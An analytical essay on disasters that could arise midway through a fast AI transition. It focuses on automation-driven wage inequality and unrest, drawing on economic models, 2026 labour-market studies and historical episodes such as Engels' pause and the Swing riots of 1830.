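# Disasters midway through a fast AI transition: unrest from inequality and attacks on untested systems

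## Harms that come before any long-run outcome

A mid-transition disaster is large-scale harm that artificial intelligence (AI) causes or enables after it has become disruptive but before its development has reached any settled long-run outcome. Writing on AI risk mostly concerns the long-run outcomes: people permanently lose control to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), a small group uses it to rule, or things go well. In a fast transition, a disaster could happen before any of these, once AI can do a good share of office work or break into a computer network. A fast transition gives laws, employers and security teams years to adjust, rather than the decades they had with earlier technologies.

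The period in question is the middle of the rising curve of AI's abilities over time. It can be called "mid-curve", though the term is not established. A single fraud carried out with a chatbot is too small to count as a mid-curve disaster, and a permanent dictatorship built on AI is excluded because it is a long-run outcome. A revolt that topples a government would be a borderline case, since it could be a disaster in its own right and also decide who controls the most powerful systems afterwards. People living through this period can't be sure how much of the curve is left, so the definition is better for sorting kinds of harm than for dating them.

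In *A Medium Scenario*, Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez (2025) sort futures into three categories of their own: "low" if new AI has little effect, "high" if superintelligence brings utopia, dystopia or extinction, and "medium" if AI has large effects short of that. Their fictional timeline assumes that AI's raw intelligence stalls a little below that of an ordinary smart person, while its reliability and ability to persist at long tasks keep improving. In the story, this is enough for most jobs, which don't require exceptional intelligence. By autumn 2026, hiring for new knowledge work has fallen by over two thirds, and there are scattered protests for job placement or a basic income. A year later, almost every trade school in America is full. They expected to get details wrong, and the hiring collapse did not arrive on their schedule. But the assumption matters more than the dates,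 and it could hold on a slower timeline.

AI may not need to be roughly human-level at everything to cause harm on this scale. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* points out that progress so far has been jagged, with systems well above people at some tasks and well below them at others. If that continues, the first society-wide damage will probably come from a system that is superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere.

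### Hammond's argument about the order of events

Samuel Hammond, an economist, gave an early and compact statement of why the middle deserves attention in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Order of AI Risks Matters* (2023). He starts from the claim that AI only has to be better than every human expert, and need not be superhuman, before its owners can copy it into billions of artificial workers. He then appeals to the Solow model, the textbook account of economic growth, in which output depends on capital *K* and labour *L*. In its common form,

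$$Y = A K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$$

so doubling both *K* and *L* doubles output *Y*. Doubling labour alone, with α at a conventional one third, raises output by about 59 percent, which is why Hammond expects capital to be the limit once software can stand in for workers. An economy growing like that would run over existing institutions well before anyone built superintelligence. And those are the institutions that would have to manage superintelligence when it came. If people bungle the later stage, he concludes, it will probably be because they bungled the earlier one.

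The growth arithmetic doesn't by itself imply state collapse, since a country can double its output and keep its courts working. Hammond supplies the missing step in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a longer series for the Foundation for American Innovation that treats governments the way the economist Ronald Coase treated firms. An organisation's shape depends on the costs of bargaining, searching for information and monitoring people, so when those costs change, the best size and shape of a government changes too. He cites work by Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who used the staggered spread of railways and telegraphs across the United States between 1817 and 1905 to show that cheaper monitoring of distant officials helped the federal bureaucracy grow. AI would change the same costs much more. Private organisations adopt it faster than the state does, and constitutional rights bar the state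 from some of its most powerful uses, so Hammond expects liberal governments to weaken relative to the society around them. Governments that notice will be tempted to clamp down. He hopes for a path between weakness and repression, which he describes with Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's image of a "narrow corridor" between anarchy and despotism.

The third part of the series, also from the Foundation for American Innovation, gives a timeline for a scenario in which the US government barely changes. Between 2024 and 2027, a few weakly autonomous AI systems leak onto the internet as malware. Job losses in office work climb from 2028. In the early 2030s, tax revenue falls as income moves from wages to capital, AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, and agencies can enforce only a small fraction of their rules. In an interview with Forethought, a research group, Hammond discussed this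 overload as a "distributed denial of service" attack on courts and regulators, a term for knocking a website offline by flooding it with requests. The largest AI models in the scenario prove quite controllable, but the state still loses its ability to govern, and by the mid-2040s no one still has the authority to stop a private company from switching on a superintelligence.

Hammond calls this scenario planning, and it shouldn't count as evidence that any of it will happen. The two versions also differ a lot on speed. The April 2023 commentary compresses economic history into "a couple months", while the September scenario takes two decades. I find the claim about the order of events sturdier than either timetable, because it requires only that disruptive AI arrives before superintelligence and that damage to institutions takes a long time to repair.

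### How fast things moved in 2026

METR, a nonprofit, tests AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a browser, a command line or an email account. It scores each model by how long a human programmer would need for the tasks the model can complete. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that this time rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The confidence interval for the 12-hour figure is 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest problems and few tasks were left that could show its limit.

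The pace of AI development may be rising. On 5 November 2026 METR published an 11-week study of Anthropic, which makes Claude. The study found that the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI's help with the research, but called that figure uncertain. Outsiders can't fully check the findings because Anthropic redacted a good deal of the report. A co-founder accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

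Benchmarks also overstate what the systems can do. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares them with figures that OpenAI and Google released on their own staff's use of AI. The longest real tasks that models completed 80 percent of the time were about 16 minutes long at OpenAI (after Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and broken tools) and about nine minutes at Google. Early in the year, METR's benchmark had put Claude Mythos Preview at four hours for the same success rate. Both companies do AI research and have strong reasons to make the tools work, so the gap is unlikely to be smaller elsewhere.

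Ordinary firms have adopted AI even more slowly. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 percent of US businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, and 37 percent of those with at least 250 employees. The bureau widened its question in November 2025 from producing goods or services to any business function, so older figures aren't directly comparable. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on the same survey, finds that 57 percent of adopters used AI in three or fewer functions. But when firms are weighted by employment, the adoption rate rises from 18 to 32 percent, and to 60 to 70 percent among very large firms in information, professional services and finance.

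Other surveys give much higher numbers, mostly because their questions and respondents differ. An executive survey of about 6,000 firms in four countries, summarised in @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), found that 69 percent of the firms used some form of AI. The executives themselves used it for about an hour and a half a week, and over 90 percent of firms reported no effect on employment in the previous three years, so AI use in 2026 seems widespread but shallow.

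### Why unrest and cyberattack

Many things could go badly wrong in this period. The possibilities in Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) include catastrophic cyberattacks, biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear misuse, and extreme wealth inequality that helps a few people take power. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, uses the word "decay" for scenarios in which AI makes civilisation more fragile without any machine takeover. In these scenarios, failures cascade through connected infrastructure, misinformation erodes shared truth, automation feeds inequality and unrest, and cheap, highly effective weapons spread. Financial instability is another possible harm, because automated trading systems could react to each other faster than people can step in.

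Unrest and cyberattacks are useful to compare because they develop at very different speeds. Unrest means collective action outside ordinary politics, from mass protest and strikes to riot and revolt. Its economic causes accumulate over years through many separate decisions. For example, one firm leaves a vacancy open, another buys software instead of hiring a trainee, and a legislature postpones a tax reform. No single decision looks like the start of a disaster, and there is time to notice the trend, though no one in particular is responsible for stopping it. A cyberattack can go from first intrusion to widespread damage in hours, so defenders have to rely mostly on what they prepared beforehand. A society could handle one of these well and the other very badly, and one emergency could use up the money, attention and trust needed for the next.

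Displacement is the loss of a job, or of much of its pay, because a machine now does the work. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, and the rest goes to owners of capital. Suppose a country's income is 100, of which 60 is wages. If machines take over work that paid 10, total income stays the same, and the displaced workers find no other paid work, the labour share falls from 60 to 50 percent. The 10 now goes to whoever owns the machines.

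A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that lets someone make it do what its owner did not allow. For example, a web form is vulnerable if it runs a visitor's text as a command. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw, such as the text that makes the server send back its files. A patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability, but it protects only the machines where it has been installed. Publishing a patch can temporarily help attackers, because it shows them where to look for the flaw on machines that don't have the patch yet.

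### Too short to matter, or slow enough to adapt

People who expect superintelligence very soon often doubt that the middle period matters much. They accept that AI able to cause serious harm will come before AI able to disempower humanity, but they think the gap will be brief, and a disaster that would happen eventually needn't happen in a short period. Nuclear and biological weapons, for example, could in principle have wrecked civilisation before advanced AI arrived, but they haven't. On this view, we should expect some alarming hacks but little that changes the course of events.

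A shorter transition carries less total risk if the risk per year stays the same. With an illustrative 5 percent annual chance of a major disaster, the chance of at least one is about 64 percent over twenty years and under 10 percent over two. But a faster transition probably raises the annual risk, because the same amount of new capability and hurried deployment arrives in less time. If the two years carry as much total risk as the twenty would have, the chance of at least one disaster is again about 64 percent.

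Speed may also make these harms worse, because people and institutions would have less time to respond. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a scenario in which the past century's technology arrives in a decade while people think and deliberate at their usual pace. This would be like everyone being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day throughout that century. Elections, court cases and training courses don't speed up just because research does. The objection that a fast transition leaves too little time for disasters is still somewhat plausible for unrest, since grievances may need years to turn into revolt. It is much less plausible for cyberattacks, which can easily happen in a short period.

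Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the opposite objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They argue that inventing AI methods, building products and adopting them each have their own speed limits. Factories saw little benefit from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until owners redesigned whole buildings and ways of working around it. A study from August 2024 found that 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but this use took up between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of work hours. Where mistakes are dangerous, they expect regulation and caution to slow adoption further. They say their argument holds even if methods improve arbitrarily quickly, so METR's finding about Anthropic doesn't refute it. The Census figures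 for 2026 look rather like what they predicted.

Slow average adoption offers less protection than it seems to, though. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect inequality to be among the downsides, and they note substantial job losses already among copywriters and translators, so an occupation can lose much of its work while the economy as a whole adapts. Two of their safety examples also involve problems that came to light only after the systems were in use. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. They cite it to explain why cautious sectors adopt complex models slowly, but hospitals were already using it when the failure was discovered. They also praise new curbs on automated trading, which were introduced after the Flash Crash of 2010.

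The bigger gap is that attackers don't have to wait for businesses to adopt AI. A criminal group can use a capable model before a fifth of American businesses have reorganised their workflows, and a vulnerability in an AI feature that a vendor switches on by default exposes firms whose staff never use it. How fast AI spreads matters a great deal for job displacement but only somewhat for cyberattacks. Serious unrest seems to need a transition speed between the two that the objectors describe, slow enough for grievances to build but too fast for wages, taxes and welfare systems to catch up.

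## How fast automation could widen inequality

Whether pay can keep up with automation depends on how quickly machines take over work and how much richer they make the economy. Economists often study this with a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, explained in their paper *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). The model treats a job as a bundle of tasks. A bookkeeper, for example, types in invoices, chases late payers and explains odd figures to the owner. Firms give each task to a worker or a machine, whichever does it more cheaply, so a new technology usually automates some of a job's tasks and leaves the rest to workers.

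When a machine takes over a task, the firm stops paying people to do it, which pushes wages down. This is the displacement effect. But the firm's costs also fall, so it can cut prices. Customers then buy more from the firm or spend what they save on something else, which raises demand for the tasks people still do. This productivity effect pushes wages up. Over a longer period, people may also find work in new tasks, such as testing software. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that new tasks roughly made up for automated ones in the United States for about four decades after the Second World War, and that automation has outpaced them since the late 1980s. Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026) argues that new technology can raise wages if it creates new tasks or new demand in related industries, but that workers also need enough power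 to claim a share of the gains.

### Three years or twenty

The average wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per worker. With *w* for the average wage, *s* for the labour share, *Y* for output and *L* for the number of workers,

$$w = s \times \frac{Y}{L}$$

In the earlier illustration, the labour share falls from 60 to 50 percent. If output per worker stays the same, the average wage drops by about 17 percent. Output per worker would have to rise by 20 percent to bring the wage back to its starting level, because 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6.

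Now suppose output per worker grows by 2 percent a year. If the labour share falls over three years, output per worker rises by only 6 percent in that time, and wages end up about 12 percent lower than at the start. If the same fall takes twenty years, output per worker rises by 49 percent, and wages end up about 24 percent higher. Workers in the slow case still earn a sixth less than they would have with an unchanged labour share, but few of them will have seen their pay go down. Workers in the fast case need a little over six more years of growth to get back to their old wage.

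Automation may itself raise growth, of course. Breaking even after three years would take growth in output per worker of about 6.3 percent a year, and the task model gives some idea of how good the machines would have to be. In its simplest version each task takes a fixed share of total spending, and the labour share is just the fraction of tasks that people do. If the number of workers and the stock of machines stay the same, automating a fraction Δ*I* of all tasks raises output by approximately

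$$\Delta \ln Y \approx \Delta I \times \ln\left(\frac{\text{cost of using a worker}}{\text{cost of using a machine}}\right)$$

If machines take over a tenth of all tasks and do them 10 percent more cheaply than people did, output rises by about 1 percent. But the labour share falls by ten points, so the average wage drops by about 16 percent. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such inventions "so-so technologies" because they are good enough to replace people but not to make the economy much richer. For wages to hold steady, workers would have to cost about six times as much as machines on the automated tasks. AI may well be that much cheaper for a routine translation, where the computing costs a few cents, but this is less likely where someone has to check every answer.

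The average wage also misses some of the harm. It covers only people who have jobs, so a displaced worker who doesn't find another one drops out of the calculation. The average can even rise if the lowest-paid workers lose their jobs.

### When machines can do almost everything

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh extend the task model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can do. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that technology automates more complex ones as it improves. Long-run wages then depend on whether human work has a maximum complexity. If the supply of ever more complex tasks is large enough, people always have something left to do and wages may rise forever. If there is a maximum and machines reach it, wages collapse, because nobody will pay a worker more than it costs to run a machine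 that does the same thing. They simulate several paths, including one where AGI takes twenty years and one where it takes five.

Wages can also fall well before full automation. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital, which here means machines, computer chips and data centres. A stripped-down version of their model shows how it works. Let *a* be the share of tasks that machines can do, *K* the number of machines and *L* the number of workers. One machine does as much as one worker on any task it can do at all, and tasks are poor substitutes for each other, so the economy needs some of each. With an elasticity of substitution of one half,

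$$Y = \left[\frac{a^2}{K} + \frac{(1-a)^2}{L}\right]^{-1}, \qquad w = \left[\frac{(1-a)\,Y}{L}\right]^2$$

These formulas hold until *a* reaches *K*/(*K*+*L*). After that, there are too many workers for the tasks that only people can do, so some have to compete directly with machines and the wage stays at 1, which is what a machine earns. The numbers below are an illustration, with the wage before any automation also set to 1.

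| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with 4 machines per worker | Wage with 9 machines per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 55% | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 70% | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| 80% | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Automation is good for workers at first. Machines make the automated tasks plentiful, so the tasks people still do become the bottleneck and pay well. Later, too many people compete for too few tasks, which pushes wages down. Suppose an economy has four machines per worker, and machines go from doing 55 percent of tasks to 80 percent before more can be built. The wage falls by over 60 percent, even though total output rises by nearly 40 percent. If the same change is slow enough for the economy to reach nine machines per worker, the wage rises by over 20 percent.

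It isn't clear which way a fast AI transition would go on this account. Software can be copied almost instantly, which favours automation in the race, but the copies need chips and electricity, and the shortage of those would slow both displacement and growth. Hammond expects the same limit. Korinek and Suh also find that wages may fall further if growth is limited by inputs that nobody can produce more of, such as land. The Hindustan Times leading article *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse* similarly argues that AI firms bidding for land and energy will reduce what people's pay can buy. It cites a Goldman Sachs prediction that data centres will account for 8.5 percent of America's peak power demand in 2027, up from 4.1 percent in 2025. However, Korinek and Suh think that automating research could raise the returns to both labour and capital.

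### Who owns the machines

A falling labour share widens inequality because far fewer people own capital than earn wages. Suppose, for illustration, that the richest tenth of a country earns 30 percent of all wages and owns 70 percent of all capital. If the labour share is 60 percent, this group receives 46 percent of national income before taxes and benefits. If the labour share falls to 50 percent, the group receives 50 percent. If everyone owned capital in proportion to their wages, the same fall would not change the distribution of income.

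Over time the effect can compound. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, cites a model by Benjamin Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo in which automation raises the return on wealth while wages at the bottom stagnate. People who already own assets then get a larger income and can save more of it. There is also some sign of concentration among firms. A study by Tania Babina and colleagues, also cited by Marciniak, found that US firms that invested more in AI grew faster in sales and employment, with the gains concentrated among larger firms. Since those firms added workers, the finding doesn't fit a simple story in which owners gain because workers lose their jobs.

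### The dispute over Engels' pause

Britain's early Industrial Revolution is the usual historical example of an economy that grew while wages hardly rose. Friedrich Engels described the condition of its factory workers in the 1840s, and Allen (2009), in *Engels’ Pause*, named the episode after him. Allen reviewed British data from 1760 to 1913 and found that in the first half of the 19th century output per worker grew, real wages stagnated, the profit rate doubled, and the share of national income going to profits rose at the expense of labour and land. His figures, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause?* (2019), show that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Wages caught up later in the century, when a worker who started out in 1790 would have been old or dead.

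If both of Allen's growth figures used the same prices, the wage identity would imply that the labour share fell by almost a quarter. Nicholas Crafts, in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, used newer data and found instead that labour's share of national income changed little. He accepted that what workers could buy with their wages grew more slowly than output per worker. Both findings can be true because a wage can be adjusted for inflation using either the prices of what the economy produces, as the wage identity requires, or the prices of what workers buy. If cloth gets cheaper and bread doesn't, a weaver's pay can keep up with the value of output and still fall behind the cost of food.

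So Crafts thought the pause in living standards was real, but not that it came from machines taking income from workers. He also found that productivity grew only modestly, which held back wages and output per worker together. He concluded that economists who want a historical example of rapid labour-saving technology badly damaging labour's share "must look elsewhere". *The jobs apocalypse*, a press article on the same debate, blames politicians rather than machines for the hardship of the period, and quotes Crafts's view that the Industrial Revolution is "not a template". Some other historians think wages grew faster than Allen's data show.

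The collapse in weavers' wages is much less controversial. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) reports that the real wages of handloom weavers more than halved between 1806 and 1820, as power looms took over their work. The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but changed his mind shortly afterwards. The wages of copywriters or junior programmers could collapse in the same way while the average wage holds up.

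The episode is a weaker guide to AI than either side tends to assume. If Crafts is right, productivity in early industrial Britain grew too slowly to show what fast automation does to wages. Productivity gains from computing have already been faster and larger than those from early steam, according to a December 2025 article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine (IMF 2025), and gains from AI could be faster still. Neither the pause in British wages nor their eventual recovery is proof of how a three-year shift would end.

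### Young workers in exposed occupations

Payroll records give the strongest sign so far that AI is reducing demand for some workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied between 3.5 and 5 million full-time US employees a month at firms that used the payroll company ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by "exposure" (how much of the work a language model could plausibly do or speed up) and compared people of the same age across the groups. Their starting point was November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

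By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81), compared with a gap of 15 percent a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found no economy-wide displacement. Total employment in their sample grew by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group.

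Firms made the change by hiring fewer young people, not by letting more of them go, and base pay barely changed. The declines also cluster in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to hand over whole tasks, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work. This is roughly what the task model would predict, and it is the part of the study that is hardest to explain in other ways.

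But the 19 percent figure is descriptive, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues say it isn't an estimate of what AI caused. Among firms with records back to 2018, young workers' employment growth was 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed group than in the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cut the difference to 9 points, and also adjusting for interest rates and remote work cut it to 8, which could be due to chance. The education adjustment is hard to interpret because AI is good at the kind of written-down knowledge that universities teach, so holding education constant may remove part of AI's real effect. Some differences between the groups also predate ChatGPT. The ADP firms are larger than average, and the gap among them is wider than in national surveys.

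A US Census Bureau working paper, *You're (not) Hired*, found a similar pattern in government records that match workers to employers. In the fifth of industry-state combinations most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 percent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because hiring fell.

### Is remote work to blame?

The jobs that AI can do tend to be jobs that people can do from home, and remote work also spread in the early 2020s. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) tried to separate the effects of AI and remote work on junior hiring, using 243 million new hires and 407 million online job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they considered each factor separately, a large difference (two standard deviations) in exposure to either one predicted a fall of about 5 percentage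 points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they put both into one calculation, the remote-work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Remote work could plausibly reduce junior hiring because beginners are harder to train and supervise over video calls.

Remote work doesn't fully explain the payroll evidence, however. When Brynjolfsson and his co-authors accounted for it using Lambert and Schindler's measure, their gap for young workers shrank only from 18 to 15 points. The results can both be right, because the two groups look at different outcomes (the number of young people employed in an occupation, and the junior share of its new hires). Remote work also doesn't easily explain why the payroll gap kept widening into mid-2026, years after the pandemic, or why it follows how people use Claude. Remote work seems to account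 for some of the decline in junior hiring, but nobody has established how much of the rest is due to AI.

Data on graduates are also mixed. The unemployment rate for 22- to 27-year-olds with a degree was 5.7 percent in June 2026, against 4.1 percent for all workers, according to New York Fed figures in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). In September, Robert Fairlie and Wu reported no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent US graduates, according to Rost and Stephany's *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026). The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, although they are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. Employ America's *Don’t Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* shows that graduates had been losing ground to other workers for years before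 generative AI was widely used.

Unemployment is only a rough measure of displacement, though. A graduate who wanted to write software and ends up managing a shop counts as employed. The payroll study found that employment grew among young people in less exposed occupations, so some may be switching, though not enough to fill the gap completely. Others may stay in education or stop looking for work. These losses still widen inequality, but they would not show up as mass unemployment.

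### New evidence from late 2026

Studies from October and November add evidence but do not settle the question. An IMF working paper by Ando and colleagues covers 110 economies. According to Rost and Stephany's summary, online vacancies fell in more exposed occupations relative to others after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for juniors than for senior staff. In Germany, Arntz and colleagues found a negative link between AI exposure and the employment of 20- to 29-year-olds. The link was not statistically significant once they allowed for remote work and the recession, which they consider the main cause.

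In the summer of 2026, Rost and Stephany ran an experiment with managers at 1,435 German firms. Each manager imagined that the firm had a lasting need for extra capacity in work beginners usually do. For half of them, chosen at random, the work was standardised, such as simple research or maintaining data. For the others, it required judgement and knowledge of context, such as preparing a recommendation for a particular client. Managers who imagined the complex work were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a beginner. So, as the task model assumes, the content of the task seems to matter more to them than whether the worker is junior.

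The managers also expected AI to lead them to hire fewer beginners and fewer experienced people over the next two years, with a larger drop for beginners. Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would hire fewer beginners but more experienced people. The managers' answers concern a hypothetical choice and an uncertain future, and they count firms rather than jobs. But they suggest that experience may protect people less than the American payroll data imply. Firms that stop training beginners will also eventually run short of experienced staff.

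### How far the forecasts are from the data

Many of the largest forecasts of job losses come from people who build AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, who expects "massive unemployment and a huge rise in profits". But Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, now says the collapse in entry-level work that he predicted probably won't happen, according to the human resources trade publication UNLEASH (2026).

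The changes measured so far are much smaller. In the payroll study, workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the sample, and a little over half of them were in the two most exposed groups. Even if AI caused the entire gap, it would amount to roughly 1 percent of all jobs in the sample. The IMF's *New Skills and AI Are Reshaping the Future of Work* (2026) reports that employment in AI-vulnerable occupations was 3.6 percent lower after five years in regions with high demand for AI skills than in regions with less demand. Adoption by firms has grown quickly, but from a very low base. According to Employ America, only 3.7 percent of US firms in the Census Bureau's survey used AI in September 2023. By early 2026 the share was roughly five times as high, though part of the rise came from the bureau broadening its survey question.

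Effects on single tasks are larger. Marciniak describes an experiment in which 453 professionals finished writing tasks 40 percent faster with ChatGPT, and a study in which 5,172 customer-support agents resolved 15 percent more problems an hour with an AI assistant. Whether workers benefit depends on whether their firm uses the gain to raise pay, serve more customers or employ fewer people. Freelancers have less protection, and those in occupations exposed to text and image generators lost work and earnings after the tools came out, even if they had a strong record with past clients. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) estimates that the time AI currently saves across whole economies is worth 3.4 percent of GDP. That is far less than the 20 percent rise in output per worker needed to offset a ten-point fall in labour's share of income, though nothing yet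 indicates that AI has caused such a fall.

Much of the disagreement about the future comes from different assumptions about the technology. O'Neill and colleagues note that low estimates of AI's economic effect are based only on the abilities of recent models, while high ones assume AGI that improves itself. Both can be reasonable given their assumptions. The employment figures for 2026 can't show which is right, because they mostly measure what firms did with systems much weaker than the ones now on sale. They are evidence against any claim that mass displacement has already begun. Amodei's forecast runs until 2030, so it hasn't failed, but it would need a very sharp acceleration from here to come true.

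Early figures may also overstate or understate the job losses from AI. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses show up before job creation. It examines how existing and new firms contributed to employment in 84 US industries between 1978 and 1998, a period when counting only established employers would have missed the jobs that later entrants brought. If AI follows the same pattern, today's figures are too gloomy. But displacement through unfilled vacancies is gradual and hard to see, and it may not stay that way. In Rost and Stephany's survey, the firms with falling revenue expected AI to reduce their hiring the most. Companies that have spent several good years learning what AI can do might cut many jobs at once in the next recession, when laid-off workers would have the least chance of finding other work.

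## When economic loss leads to revolt

Most people who lose a job look for another one, and very few of them riot. Several things have to happen before economic loss leads to unrest. The people affected have to see their loss as an injustice and not just bad luck. They need someone to blame, preferably someone who could have acted differently. They need a way to act together, because one person who smashes a machine gets arrested. They usually also have to believe that voting, bargaining and the courts won't help them. After that, a lot depends on how the state responds. If the police look too weak to stop anyone, more people join in, but if soldiers shoot at a crowd, a dispute over wages can turn into one over who should govern.

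The 2026 payroll data show displacement mainly through unfilled vacancies, which give people little to organise around. A graduate who never gets an interview can't point to the machine that took her job, and she has no colleagues to strike with. But when a company dismisses 5,000 people on one day, they know each other and whom to blame.

Chance also plays a part. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described an imaginary crowd of 100 people. One will riot unprompted, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on, until all 100 have joined. If the person who needed one companion needs two instead, the riot stops at a single person, although the crowd is almost as angry as before. This is one reason why unrest is hard to predict, and why it spreads more easily when people can see or hear what others are doing.

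### Anger or opportunity

The political scientist Ted Gurr argued in *Why Men Rebel* (1970) that people rebel because of relative deprivation, the gap between what they think they are entitled to and what they think they can get. Poor people who expect to stay poor may therefore be less rebellious than richer people whose hopes have collapsed. The gap can open when prospects fall, when expectations rise, or when both rise together and then prospects fall.

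James Davies described the last of these paths in 1962, using cases such as the Russian revolution of 1917 and the Egyptian one of 1952. His theory is called the J-curve, after the shape of a long rise followed by a sharp drop. If a worker's pay rises by 3 percent a year for twenty years and then falls by 10 percent, she is still over 60 percent better off than at the start, but she earns about an eighth less than she had come to expect. The theory's weakness is that Davies started from revolutions and looked backwards. Many countries have had a boom followed by a slump without a revolution.

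Peter Turchin, who studies long cycles in history, puts more weight on people near the top. A society can produce more ambitious, educated people than it has positions for, and some of those who miss out will put their skills into fighting the system. He combines this with two other pressures in an index of political stress,

$$\Psi = \text{MMP} \times \text{EMP} \times \text{SFD}$$

where MMP is the potential to mobilise the masses (which rises as wages fall behind), EMP is the potential to mobilise would-be elites, and SFD is the financial distress of the state. Because the terms multiply, doubling the first two makes the stress four times as high, while a solvent and trusted government keeps it low whatever else happens. In 2010 Turchin forecast that instability in the United States would peak around 2020, which looks impressive in hindsight. But it is only one forecast, and researchers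 have a lot of freedom in choosing what to measure for each term.

Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler doubted that anger explains why some countries have civil wars. Nearly every country has groups with serious grievances, but few have civil wars, so they thought the difference might be whether rebels can pay for a rebellion and survive it. In *Greed and Grievance in Civil War* (2004), they examined 79 civil wars between 1960 and 1999. War was more likely where income was low, growth was slow, few boys went to secondary school and the country depended on exports of raw materials, which rebels can seize and sell. Income inequality had no significant effect. They acknowledged that low income is ambiguous evidence, because a poor young man has both less to lose by fighting and more to be angry about.

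In 2011, Lars-Erik Cederman, Nils Weidmann and Kristian Gleditsch reached a different conclusion by measuring inequality between ethnic groups instead of individuals. They combined maps of where groups live with estimates of local economic output and found that groups much richer or much poorer than their country's average were more likely to fight the government.

Both findings can be true. If a country has four workers who earn 10, 10, 30 and 30, the usual measures of income inequality give the same figure however the workers divide into ethnic groups. If each of two groups has one low earner and one high earner, their average incomes are equal. If one group has both low earners, its average income is a third of the other's, and its members already share a language, leaders and neighbourhoods through which they can organise.

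Copywriters and junior programmers have much weaker ties to one another than that. AI displacement would look more like the dangerous kind of inequality if it followed an existing division, such as one between regions or generations. Civil wars are also a limited guide to unrest in rich countries, because a general strike doesn't need the revenue from diamonds or other resources that some rebellions rely on.

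### Threshing machines in 1830

In August 1830, farm labourers in Kent began a wave of arson, looting and machine breaking that spread across 45 English counties. They sent threatening letters signed with the name of a fictional leader, Captain Swing. Their main target was the threshing machine, which separates grain from its husks. Labourers had earned up to half of their winter income from threshing by hand, and a horse-powered machine raised output per worker about fivefold.

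*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) provides the best evidence that labour-saving technology can cause unrest. Caprettini and Voth used advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and farming surveys to count threshing machines in 9,674 parishes, then matched the counts with records of over 3,000 riots. Riots broke out in 13.6 percent of the parishes without a recorded machine and in 26.1 percent of those with one.

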